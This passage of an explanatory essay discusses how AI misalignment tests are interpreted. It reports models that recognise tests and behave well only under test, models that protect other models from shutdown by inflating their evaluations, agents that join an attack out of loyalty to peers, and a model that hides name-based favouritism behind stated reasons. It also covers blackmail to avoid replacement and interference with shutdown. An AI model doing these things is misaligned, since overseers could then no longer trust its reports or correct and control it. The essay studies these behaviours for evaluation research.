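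A second test could also help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, 72% of the models flagged by both would be misaligned, but 36 of the 100 misaligned models would not be flagged by both. The errors of two preference tests would probably not be independent, because a badly worded outcome or a misleading persona could affect both. A different kind of test, such as a search through the model's actions in real use, would be a better second test.

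A developer rarely has thousands of unrelated models to screen, so the 1% would usually be a judgement about one model. Someone who initially put the chance of misalignment at 10% would raise it to 64% after the same flag. Two experts could therefore accept the same test result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

### When the model recognises the test

Recent models often suspect that they are in a test, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.2. In the UK institute's experiments, the Claude 4.5 models voiced this suspicion more than the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read. The causes of suspicion were hard to predict, and even a blatant conflict between the model's goals and people's goals only about doubled the odds of it.

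Models can also notice when testers have tampered with a conversation. Some safety tests insert text as though the model had written it, then observe how the model continues. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that the model answered the same way across seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the other option. When asked about such text, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of the insertions and never said that its own writing had been inserted. Models also often returned to their usual choice without mentioning the inserted text, so counting only the suspicions they voice will underestimate the problem.

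This matters more for a good result than for a bad one, because a misaligned model has a reason to behave well in a test, while an aligned model has no comparable reason to behave badly. If half of the misaligned models in the invented screen recognise the test and behave well, the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

| Result | Evidence if no model recognises the test | Evidence if half of the misaligned models do |
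|---|---|---|
| Flag | 16 to 1 for misalignment | 8 to 1 for misalignment |
| Pass | 4.8 to 1 for alignment | 1.6 to 1 for alignment |

These ratios measure how much each result changes the odds of misalignment. A flag still multiplies those odds by eight, but a pass now provides little evidence about the model. An aligned model that takes a scenario for fiction may act out the villain's part, which would raise the false-alarm rate and make a flag weaker evidence too.

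Claude Opus 5 did better than any other recent model on welfare and alignment tests, but Mowshowitz wrote in his review that the result looked to him more like evidence of the "best test taker". A developer can't settle whether he is right by repeating the same tests. Evidence from ordinary use, or from tests that a model can't tell apart from ordinary use, is harder for the model to anticipate.

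### Regard for other models

Some preferences could affect safety without being obviously bad. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied whether models show consideration for one another. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for the other's own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm something that may have welfare. Their November preprint, from Anthropic's Fellows Program, covers five models in seven settings. The four main settings gave the model these roles:

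- a manager whose subagent receives hostile comments on its code
- a coworker that can give up its places in a queue for computing time
- a peer that sees another agent struggling with a mathematical proof
- a researcher whose instructions describe an experiment that might harm another model.

Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard in 38% of cases on average, and the other models in 27–32%. The models also differed in the type of regard they showed. Opus 4.8 was generous with comfort but less so with resources, while GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern. Grok 4.3 had the second-lowest average but was the most willing to give up its places in the queue. When acting as researchers, some models added protections that nobody had requested. In experiments with impossible tasks, Opus 4.8 gave the subject a way to leave 29% of the time.

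A model that cared about other models could undermine oversight by shielding them from monitoring, modification and shutdown, which might all count as harming them. Developers also use one model to check another's work, which fails if the two cooperate against the developer. In an earlier study cited by Cassel and colleagues, all eight leading models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, for example by inflating its evaluation.

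Nobody has shown that welfare regard causes such collusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from "a general inclination to help their peers", but the agents may have thought of the whole group as themselves. In the two research tasks that Cassel and colleagues considered most valuable for safety, the models almost never refused or changed the purpose of the work. The researchers saw no covert sabotage in any experiment.

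The clearest warning was that Opus 4.8's favouritism depended on the other agent's name rather than its behaviour. In a setting where agents compete for resources, the researchers separately varied which model the other agent was and which name it carried. Opus 4.8 gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when GPT-5.5 was labelled Opus 4.8, but to another copy of Opus 4.8 in only 15% of cases when that copy was labelled GPT-5.5.

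The model seldom mentioned this favouritism in its explanations. It usually cited efficiency when it shared with an agent labelled Claude, and the need to focus on its own task when it refused agents with other labels. A user who read only the explanations would not discover the bias. A model that monitors other agents might overlook problems in models from its own family if it had the same bias.

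Opus 4.8 also showed more concern for larger models (a rank correlation of 0.86 across 66 models) and for agents that expressed more distress, and it intervened less when doing so had greater downsides. Real concern for welfare would predict some of this, but the same behaviour could come from general helpfulness, a dislike of anything that looks like suffering, or an assumption that the agents share a goal. Cassel and colleagues accept that their tests don't distinguish between these motives. The difference would matter to a developer, because a model that was only being helpful might stop protecting other agents when told to, while one that cared about them might look for another way to protect them.

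### Gathering evidence about motives

*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a LessWrong post by a member of the UK institute's team, explains why demonstrations of misbehaviour rarely settle questions about motive. It distinguishes three claims:

- **A.** The best current safety training works well enough to prevent flagrantly misaligned actions.
- **B.** It doesn't, and models sometimes take such actions, for whatever reason.
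- **C.** It doesn't, and the reason is one that theories of misalignment predict, such as instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek survival and resources.

According to the post, Anthropic's experiments in which models blackmailed people are strong evidence against A but don't help to choose between B and C. A model might blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, or because the prompt reads like a thriller in which blackmail comes next. An easy fix would still be possible under B, whereas C would suggest a much harder problem.

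To tell such motives apart, researchers have to say what they think the model believes, what it wants, and how it decides. They can then work out which changes to the scenario should alter its behaviour. Here is an invented example about a model that interferes with its own shutdown.

| Possible motive | Change to the scenario | Expected effect if this is the motive |
|---|---|---|
| It prefers to keep running | Remove the threat of shutdown but keep the opportunity to interfere | Much less interference |
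| It wants to finish its assigned task | Promise that another system will finish the task | Much less interference |
| It thinks the operator ordered the shutdown by mistake | Have the operator confirm the order | Much less interference |
| It is acting out a dramatic story | Describe the same facts in a dull way | Much less interference |

Removing the threat of shutdown would reduce interference under all of these explanations, so the researchers could not tell which one is right from that change alone. They would have to compare the effects of all four changes.

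The way researchers find misbehaviour can also mislead them. They often rewrite a scenario until the model misbehaves. If they then remove the threat, the rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no special influence, because they picked a version with an unusually high rate. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this error by adjusting their scenarios using random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

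Reading the transcripts is also necessary. In one of their environments, an employee asked the model to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always complied unless their own goals conflicted with the employee's. In those conflicts, they often held off to ask the employee for clarification. This might be a sensible response to a tense situation, even though the drop in compliance looks like a model protecting its own interests.

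The LessWrong post proposes judging explanations by how well they predict behaviour in environments that weren't used to develop them. The predictions could come from a statistical model, a language model that reads the scenario, or methods that examine activations. The post's author concedes that the team's own paper did not meet this standard, partly because environments take so much work to build. An obvious benchmark is the average behaviour of other models, which was the most accurate predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's study. A developer has little reason to rely on a theory of one model's motives that predicts its behaviour no better than that average does.
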